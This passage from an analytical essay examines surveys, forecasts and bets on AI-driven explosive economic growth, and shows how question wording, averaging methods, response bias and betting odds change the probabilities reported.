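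But the cap hides the forecasts that matter most for explosive growth. If Bayesian Investor answered this survey as in February, they gave more than a 90% chance to growth above 10%. That answer alone would add 2.6 percentage points to the average of the 35 superforecasters in the calculation, over six times the published 0.4%. The published figure may be lower because the cap changed the answers 11%, 32% and 85% to 10% each, which leaves no probability on growth above 10%.

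The choice of period has a similar effect. One economist wrote that AI would raise growth most while firms were adopting it, so growth might be much lower in 2045–2050 after a boom from 2040 to 2045. If the economy grew by 20% a year from 2035 to 2044 and by 3% a year afterwards, a perfect forecast for 2045–2050 would be 3%. Davidson's definition and the August 2026 bet both count a single fast year, so neither matches a five-year average for the late 2040s.

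Without a fitted curve, the raw answers show only that about three-quarters of the economists gave less than a 10% chance, all things considered, to average growth above 7% in the late 2040s, and therefore less than 10% to growth above 15%. This rules out figures like Besiroglu's for most of the profession, at least for that period, but it does not distinguish an economist who thinks explosive growth has a 5% chance from one who thinks it has a 0.001% chance. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask them directly how likely growth is to exceed 15% in any year before 2050.

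## What AI researchers and superforecasters estimate

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters a similar question, but about world output and with a deadline of 2100. Most other surveys of AI researchers cover events more directly related to AI, such as machines surpassing people or technology advancing faster. They have produced much higher percentages, which are easy to mistake for probabilities of explosive growth.

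### A direct question about 15% growth

The institute asked the question in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, partly in teams. The experts specialized in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general. Participants estimated the probability that, in at least one year up to 2100, world real GDP would exceed 115% of its highest level in any earlier full year. The August 2026 bet uses the same percentage, but applies it to US output per person and has a 2033 deadline.

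In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar reports a median of 2.75% for superforecasters and 19% for experts. The expert median probably reflects few people's answers, since only ten of the experts who completed a follow-up survey had answered this question in the tournament.

In the follow-up, from November 2022 to February 2023, the institute repeated the question and also asked two others. One was about "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as exactly the same jump in world output. The other was about AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or AI that transforms the world as much as that would. The table gives the medians. Its first row includes only people who also took part in the follow-up.

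| Event | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% growth by 2100, tournament | 2.75% | 16.9% | 25% |
| 15% growth by 2100, follow-up | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| "Transformative AI" (15% growth) by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |

The AI experts' median was 15% for 2070 but 5% for 2100, a contradiction because the later deadline can't have the lower probability. Perhaps some of them reacted to the name "transformative AI" more than to its definition. Only 23 AI experts answered the follow-up and only five answered the tournament question, so it is unclear whether their opinion was closer to 5% or to 25%. The superforecasters stayed between 2.75% and 4% throughout.

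These medians also give a rough idea of where the groups disagreed. If 15% growth by 2070 would require AGI, dividing the probability of that growth by the probability of AGI gives the chance of such growth if AGI arrives by then. The result is 29% for superforecasters and 64% for all experts. Superforecasters were about half as confident as experts both that AGI would arrive and that the growth would follow if it did.

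This calculation depends heavily on the definition of AGI. Superforecasters in the tournament also gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. Together with their 2.75% estimate for growth, this implies a less than 4% chance of 15% growth by 2100 even if he does. They evidently expected him to apply the term to machines that would not change the economy much.

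*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views over months of argument, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that came due by mid-2025, so neither has the better record so far.

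### What would follow human-level AI

Earlier pollsters mostly asked what would happen if human-level AI arrived. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions after reaching that level. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

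The 75% depends heavily on who took part. Of the 170 answers, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, and their median was 90%. The median was 60% among participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, 55% among members of a Greek AI association and 50% among some of the most cited AI researchers. Without the Oxford group, the overall median would have been between 50% and 60%. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the Oxford conferences, and 65% of the attendees invited to the survey replied, compared with 29% of the most cited researchers.

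If machines surpassed people within two years, that would suggest an intelligence explosion, while thirty years would allow for progress at an ordinary pace. Neither figure measures economic output, since the question was only about how well machines can work.

The research group AI Impacts came closer to asking about growth with a question on the pace of technology. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results of the last round, which had 2,778 participants. The survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, since it requires that machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

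Respondents considered the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, its improvements would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. Within five years, the argument continues, this loop could make progress more than ten times as fast. They then said how likely they thought it was that the argument was "broadly correct". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the full distribution for the first round:

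| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of researchers in 2016 |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

The median was in the 41–60% ("about even") band, where it stayed in 2022 and 2023, though only a fifth of respondents chose that answer and the most popular was 0–20%. Taking the middle of each band gives an average of about 43%. AI Impacts gave many questions to random subsets of respondents, so far fewer people answered this one than took the survey. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists 232 answers in 2016, 386 in 2022 and 299 in 2023.

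Of the questions put to AI researchers, this may be the closest to a growth singularity. If output per person kept pace with technology, progress ten times as fast would mean growth of about 20% a year instead of 2%. But the researchers were judging an argument, and its conclusion was only that the loop "could" have this effect, so someone who put the chance of a tenfold speed-up at 30% might still be almost certain that the argument was correct. The researchers also had to assume that AI already did nearly all research. And some might have been thinking of inventions and scientific discoveries that take decades to affect output.

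Researchers also estimated the chances of two events following high-level machine intelligence. The median probability of a dramatic increase in the pace of global technological progress was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. For machines vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians were 10% and 60%. Only the last of these four medians changed after 2016, when it was 50%. The estimates were much more stable than the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving, which moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023 alone.

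Multiplying the 50% for 2047 by the 20% gives a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence arrives by 2047 and dramatically speeds up technology within two years. This is a rough guide, partly because researchers who were asked about automating occupations instead of tasks gave a date of 2116. "Dramatic" is also not defined numerically, so the 10% cannot be used as the probability of 15% or 20% growth.

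Scott Alexander, the blogger to whom deBoer offered a bet, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* how long after AGI there will be an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled resources such as laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance of less than two years and a 50% chance of less than ten. By AGI he means AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which he thinks is 50% likely by 2034. If the length of the gap does not depend on when AGI arrives, his estimates imply at least a 25% chance of such an AI by 2044.

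A hundredfold speed-up is much larger than the tenfold one in the AI Impacts survey, but it would not guarantee explosive growth, because people might not let the AI control the factories. Alexander himself gives only a 50% chance that AI will do half of all knowledge work within ten years of being able to do nearly all of it.

### How much AI will matter by 2040

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Because the institute surveys the same people each time, it can see whether individuals change their minds, which separate surveys of different people cannot show.

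In the panel's first wave and again in April and May 2026, participants rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which has a familiar example for each level. The percentages are averages from the 2026 wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The first row is 100% minus the sum of the other rows.

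| Level | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | Credit cards (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Among the experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The experts and superforecasters on this panel agree almost exactly on AI's importance, but the two groups in the 2022 tournament, which had a different mix of experts, were far apart on growth.

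A technology's importance does not reliably predict its effect on growth. Electricity is at level 8, yet US output per person kept to its 2% trend while electricity spread. Agriculture multiplied the growth rate of world output many times, but the rate started near zero, so output still took centuries to double. AI could therefore reach level 9 without growth coming near 15%. But if AI caused the economy to start doubling every few years, it would surely be rated at level 9 or 10. On that assumption, the experts' 35% for the top two levels is an upper limit on the probability they give to AI-driven explosive growth by 2040.

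In June and July 2026 the institute asked the panel about economic growth. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades (the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. The chance of 15% growth must therefore be no higher than one in ten, even assuming rapid AI progress. The question covers only 2050, so it would not capture a boom in the 2030s that had ended by then.

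The median estimate for developing economies was close to 6%, not far above their 4.4% growth in 2025. Some participants argued that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty, in which workers move from farms and small trades into more productive jobs. If they are right, explosive growth in world output would have to come mostly from rich countries.

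An earlier wave, in November and December 2025, covered the mechanism of an intelligence explosion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the world's largest data centers to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That growth of about 17% a year is fast for construction but in line with the International Energy Agency's projections. The forecast does not rule out an explosion in software, which in some of the models described earlier needs no additional chips.

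Panelists also forecast when most of them would agree that AGI exists. The definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance by 2100 and, if it happens by then, a median date of 2050. An expert with these beliefs would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50) and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. The definition doesn't require robots or physical work, so such AI could still face all the bottlenecks in Clancy's list.

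### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled led several forecasters to revise their dates within weeks. The AI Futures Project, which had made one of the bets on fast growth, published the sharpest revision on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all say that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose.

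The same group had reported in August that its forecasts had barely changed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, then gave even odds to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group now infers from METR's report that AI is speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, its model had given less than a 4% chance of that speedup in November.

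Lifland and colleagues updated the model by discarding the simulated futures that did not match this speed-up. In the remaining futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. The filtering assumes that the model was right and something unlikely happened, but when an event with a probability below 4% occurs, the model may well be wrong. They looked for the error but reached no strong conclusions. The methods also confirm one another less than their similar dates suggest, because most of them depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its employees report about their own work.

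Others who follow the subject closely drew weaker conclusions from the same evidence. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the default. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), expects superintelligence by 2030 but gives no percentage.

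Patel then hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who wrote the 2023 paper on explosive growth with Besiroglu. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they disagree mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

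A forecast of an intelligence explosion cannot substitute for a forecast of growth, as Erdil's views show. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Besiroglu expected AGI to take another three decades and found an intelligence explosion implausible, but were convinced that explosive growth would come, with the economy doubling every year or two, or growing by at least 41% a year. The argument in their 2023 paper does not depend on a sudden leap in intelligence.

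### Why these percentages cannot be averaged

The table collects the main estimates. Figures from surveys are medians, except for the average in the row on agriculture.

| Source | Date | Event | Deadline | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Machines greatly surpass every human in most professions | 2 years after human-level AI | 10% |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Same | 30 years after human-level AI | 75% |
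| Hadshar, superforecasters | 2022 | World output 15% above its earlier peak | 2100 | 2.75% |
| Hadshar, experts | 2022 | Same | 2100 | 19% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | None | 41–60% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Technological progress speeds up dramatically | 2 years after high-level machine intelligence | 20% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Same | 30 years after high-level machine intelligence | 80% |
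| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI matters at least as much as agriculture | 2040 | 35% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | June–July 2026 | Advanced economies grow by at least 10%, given rapid AI progress | In 2050 | 10% |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Patel, on Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | 20% |
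| Patel, on Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Same | Before 2029 | Over 50% |

One person could assign very different probabilities to the outcomes in this table without contradiction. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to much faster technological progress within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence, 35% to AI mattering as much as agriculture by 2040, and 3% to world growth of 15% by 2100. These estimates are consistent if the forecaster believes that discoveries rarely turn into output quickly enough for 15% growth. Their average, 39%, is meaningless because the three estimates are for different events.

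The rows differ as much in their deadlines as in the events they cover. "Two years after human-level AI" could mean 2030 or 2090, and people who think such AI will never exist can still answer the question. The rows also represent very different numbers of people, so a simple average would give Erdil as much weight as hundreds of researchers.

The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to differing definitions. The review, which language models drafted under human direction, also finds that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. In the table, this second kind of disagreement is visible only between people who forecast the same event by the same date, such as Erdil and Kokotajlo, or the experts and superforecasters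 of 2022.

Multiplying the probability of an intelligence explosion by the probability that explosive growth would follow gives the probability of explosive growth by that route. Clancy's 10–20% and Besiroglu's 65% are estimates of a probability similar to the second one. If the same figures held after an intelligence explosion, Erdil's 20% chance of an intelligence explosion would imply a 2–4% chance of explosive growth with Clancy's estimate and 13% with Besiroglu's. A 50% chance of an intelligence explosion, the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, would imply 5–10% or about 33%. Switching from Clancy's estimate to Besiroglu's therefore changes the result more (by a factor of roughly 3 to 6.5) than switching from Erdil's 20% to 50% does (a factor of 2.5). For Erdil, the product would leave out most of the probability of explosive growth, because he expects such growth even without an intelligence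 explosion.

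## How wording and averaging change the percentage

Two surveys about the same event can produce different results because of how the question is worded or which formula is used to combine the answers. AI Impacts measured the effect of wording by randomly assigning AI researchers to different versions of its questions, so the groups should have held similar opinions.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

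Half the researchers received a list of dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by each. The other half received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and said how many years it would take to reach each one. Both methods measure the same curve of probability over time, so the two groups should have put the 50% point at about the same date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023 the 50% point was 17 years away for the group that named years and 34 years away for the group that named probabilities. The often-quoted date of 2047 combines these two results, roughly 2040 and 2057. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed a gap in the same direction.

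It is unclear why this happens. Perhaps people who see a list of dates running to 50 years infer that 50 years is a reasonable time to wait. Most of the growth questions described above also fix a deadline and ask for a probability, including the 2022 tournament's question about 15% growth by 2100. If the effect carries over, the same people would forecast explosive growth sooner when asked for the year by which it has an even chance of happening.

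A second pair of wordings produced a much larger gap. Researchers gave 2047 as the date for "all tasks" and 2116 for "all occupations", 69 years later. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, but it was more than 60 years later in all three surveys.

The two questions differed in other ways too. Before the question about "all occupations", researchers estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That probably drew their attention to the hardest cases. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The 69-year gap therefore reflects all these differences, and nobody knows how much of it comes from the word "occupations".

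### What 23% of a panel means

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, contains the first results from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid AI progress) as the best match for the progress made. The average expert's estimate for the rapid scenario was 23%. The report described this as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030, though panelists had not given a probability for any scenario. The scenarios were close to those in the institute's later survey of economists.

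Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 10% likely. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. The overall share she should expect is 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 20% = 26%, so her belief of 10% would appear in the report as 26%.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal pointed out that there is a third question between these two, which is how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" more often than any other scenario. In the example, that probability is 10%, because "rapid" would come first only if progress really was rapid. But it can differ from the panelist's own probability of rapid progress. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects "rapid" to come first 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it is not. Their answer to the third question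 is then 36%.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, the post that began the dispute, compares reading a predicted share of experts as a probability to reading a forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote as a 55% chance that he will win. Its other example is a question about what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. The true share will be close to 0% or 100%, so the post's author could not see how to get a probability from the answers. But the institute scores answers by squared error, which makes the best answer the average of the possible shares, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should therefore answer 51%. The institute's reading would have been correct if everyone expected the panel to be unanimous and right, which is a reasonable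 expectation for volcanoes but not for AI progress.

Moreover, few panelists are likely to have done this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and titotal mentions a superforecaster on the panel who admitted misreading it. Nobody can convert the 23% into a probability without knowing which question each person answered.

Another objection was that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress, so respondents may have taken the middle one as normal and shifted all their answers upward. The slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while the Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covers outcomes below the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached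 that scenario. A year later, at least its software tasks no longer look ambitious. The reply shows that people could answer the question sensibly, but it doesn't rule out that the choice of scenarios influenced their answers. To measure that influence, the institute would have to give a different set of scenarios to a random half of the panel.

In early December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording of *Introducing LEAP*, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. It also said that the report's main findings did not depend on this question. Both points seem fair, but they support asking about the panel in addition to asking directly how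 likely the scenario is. titotal recommends asking for each person's own probability first and then for a forecast of the panel's verdict.

In its later survey of economists, the Forecasting Research Institute did ask for probabilities, but again they were probabilities of a panel's verdict. The institute nevertheless reports in its summary that economists assign a 14% chance to the rapid scenario itself "materializing". If an economist expected the panel to be wrong 10% of the time whether or not the scenario happened, an answer of 14% would correspond to a belief of only 5% that it would happen (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14).

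### Very small probabilities

Many economists probably consider 15% growth very unlikely, and people find it hard to express such beliefs as numbers, partly because they round. Someone who believes the probability is 1% but thinks in steps of five has to answer either 0%, which rules the event out, or 5%, which is five times what they believe. Rounding matters little near 50%. It may be one reason why three differently worded questions about human extinction or permanent disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey all had medians of 5% or 10%.

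Some people write 50% when they mean that they have no idea. If 90 economists give explosive growth a 1% chance and another 10 write 50% for this reason, the mean is 5.9%, nearly six times the estimate of everyone who had an opinion.

Listing the ways an event could happen tends to raise the probability people assign to it. An economist asked about 15% growth by 2050 might say 2%. If asked separately about growth from automated research, robots, a war mobilization and a new source of energy, the same economist might give each 1% or 2%, and the total could reach 6%. Some of the increase may make the estimate more accurate, because the list reminds the economist of forgotten routes. But some of it arises because people rarely give a specific, vividly described possibility less than 1%.

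Numbers in the question can also act as anchors, pulling answers toward them. The largest measured effect of this kind comes from a Forecasting Research Institute experiment with college graduates. Those asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others had to answer in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

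The experiment both changed the format and added the examples, so its results don't show which change mattered. One commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* blamed the many low-probability examples. Another expected the effect to persist with almost no examples, because people know odds from lotteries and percentages from elections. Experts may be less easily swayed than college graduates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests that quantitative training may help, but does not test whether experts are less affected.

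Neither median can be taken as the true belief, because a percentage scale makes it awkward to answer 1 in 10,000 and a list of freak accidents makes it awkward to answer 1 in 20. A fairer set of comparisons would cover the whole range, for example one coin landing heads (1 in 2), five in a row (1 in 32), ten in a row (about 1 in 1,000) and twenty in a row (about 1 in a million). This range matters for growth forecasts because the typical economist's answers in the rapid scenario are consistent with a probability of growth above 15% anywhere from 1 in 32 to 1 in 2 million. A direct question could narrow that down, but the answers would depend partly on the format, so the safest design would randomly assign respondents to use percentages or odds and report both results.

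Research on how people understand probabilities gives only modest support for switching to odds or frequencies. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), a review that covers weather forecasting, describes one study in which people understood percentages better than frequencies, contrary to earlier findings. In another series of experiments, the format mattered much less than whether the forecast gave the probability of the event relevant to the decision, such as winds above 20 knots for an official deciding whether to warn of them.

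Answers close to zero are also sensitive to errors in the model behind them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an economist's model gives 15% growth a chance of one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, and a 5% chance of such growth if it is, the overall probability is about 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000, almost all of it from the possibility of error. An economist who reports one in a million is therefore also claiming to be nearly certain that the model is sound.

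### Combining 1%, 10% and 50%

Suppose three forecasters give explosive growth a 1%, a 10% and a 50% chance. The mean of their estimates is 20.3% and the median is 10%. A third method averages the odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. The three odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.104, which corresponds to a probability of 0.104/1.104, or 9.4%.

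The other rows of the table show what happens when one forecaster becomes more extreme.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 33.7% | 10% | 17.8% |

The mean is the right choice if one of the three forecasters understands the economy and we cannot tell which. It also keeps probabilities consistent. If each person's figures for slow, moderate and rapid progress add up to 100%, the means do too. But a few high answers can dominate it, even if they come from people who wrote 50% because they had no idea.

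The median limits the effect of such answers because it doesn't depend on how far the extremes are from the middle. This makes sense if the extreme answers are mostly mistakes, but it loses information if they come from people who have noticed something important. Medians for separate scenarios also need not add up to 100%.

The geometric mean of odds treats each forecast as a judgment about the strength of the evidence. If new evidence triples all three forecasters' odds, the geometric mean triples too, so combining the forecasts before or after the evidence comes in gives the same result. The simple mean lacks this property. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.01%, which is the kind of difference that question formats can create. A single answer of 0% would make the result 0%, regardless of the other answers.

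Forecasts of a growth rate, rather than a probability, can be combined in two ways, and the choice between them matters even more for explosive growth. Suppose one economist is sure that growth will be between 1% and 3%, and another is sure it will be between 18% and 22%. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance of growth above 15%. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives a forecast of 9.5% to 12.5%, which excludes growth above 15% and which neither economist believes.

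The Forecasting Research Institute combined forecasts in two ways in its study of economists. For its main results, it took the median of everyone's low, middle and high values separately. It cited Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, who found some evidence that combining values this way is more accurate than averaging probabilities. To show disagreement, it averaged the fitted probability curves. For growth in 2025–2029 with rapid AI progress, the economists' 80% range was 1.2–5.5% by the first method and 1.2–6.4% by the second. These ranges are similar because few economists expected extreme outcomes. The evidence on accuracy may not apply to a question on which a minority expects explosive growth, and it does not establish which of the three averages to use for a single probability.

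Some researchers have looked for a way to give better forecasters more weight before anyone knows the outcome. In the 2022 tournament, participants also predicted each other's answers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters whose predictions were most accurate put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the least accurate fifth put it at 7%. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The accurate predictors may have understood the arguments better. But people tend to assume that others agree with them, which lets anyone with a typical opinion predict well without understanding anyone else, so weighting by this measure could just remove unusual views.

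An average is least useful when it falls between two groups that disagree for lasting reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI and people skeptical of the danger discussed their reasons at length, yet their forecasts of an existential catastrophe stayed about 20 percentage points apart. The institute expected that resolving one of the most important near-term questions it had identified would close only about 1 point of that gap. Clancy's 10–20% and Besiroglu's 65% for explosive growth differ in the same way. Their average, about 40%, would reflect neither man's view of how an economy with human-level AI works, so it is better to give both figures and explain why they differ.

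### Who answers and what they know

Even with perfect wording and averaging, a survey can still mislead if the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. Suppose respondents give an event a 20% chance on average, while nonrespondents would have given it 1%. With a response rate of 15%, the true average for the profession is 3.9%. With a rate of 3%, as in the institute's survey of economists and AI experts, it is 1.6%. The 20% and 1% are invented for illustration, and nobody can measure the real gap without persuading nonrespondents to answer.

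To limit the problem, AI Impacts paid participants and revealed little about the subject in the invitation, so that people with strong opinions about AI would have no special reason to accept. In 2023, 15% of the researchers it contacted took part, which is normal for a large survey of experts. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, which suggests that enthusiasts and worriers did not dominate the survey. Less obvious differences among respondents can also affect the result. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America, so a survey with more graduates of Asian universities would have produced an earlier date.

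People who stay on a panel for years can also be self-selected for interest. LEAP's sample of the general public consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier studies. The institute reweights the sample to match the US population, but this does not correct for their enthusiasm.

Profession made little difference on the LEAP panel. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts in pairs, only 7.8% of the 408 comparisons were statistically significant, not far above the 5% expected by chance. Most of those questions were about AI and its uses. In the survey about the economy, AI experts expected noticeably faster growth than economists did in the rapid scenario, so the choice of experts may matter more for questions about economic output.

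One solution is to use each group's estimates only for its own subject. AI experts gave the rapid scenario a 16% chance, and the economists' fitted curves put the chance of growth above 10% in the late 2040s at 5% if that scenario happened. Multiplying these gives 0.8%. Reversing the roles, with the economists' 14% for the scenario and the AI experts' 10.4% for growth, gives 1.5%. Both products are affected by the 10% cap on growth answers and cover only the rapid scenario. The first combination looks more sensible, but it assumes that economists know best what would happen in an economy unlike any they have studied. Using superforecasters instead has no clear advantage, because their record in the 2022 tournament is so far no better than that of the experts.

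## What betting odds and interest rates reveal about beliefs

Unlike survey respondents, bettors and investors lose money when they are wrong, which is a reason to take their beliefs seriously. Economists can infer those beliefs by converting a bet or a bond price into a probability, but the usual conversion fails when the event itself would change what money is worth.

### Odds as a boundary

If a person stakes *S* to win *W* on an event they think has probability *p*, they expect to break even when *p* × *W* = (1 − *p*) × *S*. The implied probability is therefore *S*/(*S* + *W*).

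| Bet | Stake on the event | Stake against it | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill against Moll | $10,000 | $40,000 | 20% |
| Barnett against Sanders | $1,000 in shares | $4,000 in shares | 20% |
| Barnett against Caplan | $500 in shares | $2,000 in shares | 20% |
| Karnofsky against Caplan | $1,000 | $5,000 | 17% |

Perhaps none of these people believes the figure in the last column, since the backer's probability is above it and the opponent's is below. Sanders, for example, co-wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023). Suppose he also gives Barnett's conditions a 1% chance, while Barnett gives them 50%. Sanders then expects to gain 0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $4,000, or $950, and Barnett expects to gain $1,500. Both would have expected to gain at any odds between 1:1 and 99:1.

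The exact odds within such a range depend on bargaining and a preference for round numbers. Three of the four bets have odds of exactly 4:1, though one is about 15% growth in the United States by 2033 and the other two are about 30% growth in the world by 2043. Careful estimates of such different events would be unlikely to all come to 20%.

One could learn more about Moll's belief by asking for the longest odds he would offer. If he would still bet at 19:1, his probability is below 5%. But bettors have a reason not to disclose their longest odds while negotiating, since the other side would demand better terms if it knew them.

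### What a dollar is worth after a singularity

The formula assumes that a dollar won is as useful as a dollar lost. A backer of explosive growth, however, collects only if the economy is booming, when they may be much richer and have less need of the money. Let *w* be the value of a dollar in that world compared with a dollar in a normal one. The backer now breaks even when *p* × *w* × *W* = (1 − *p*) × *S*, so the boundary moves to

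*p* = *S*/(*S* + *wW*)

| Value of a dollar, *w* | Boundary at odds of 4:1 | Boundary at odds of 5:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 9% |
| 1 | 20% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 67% |

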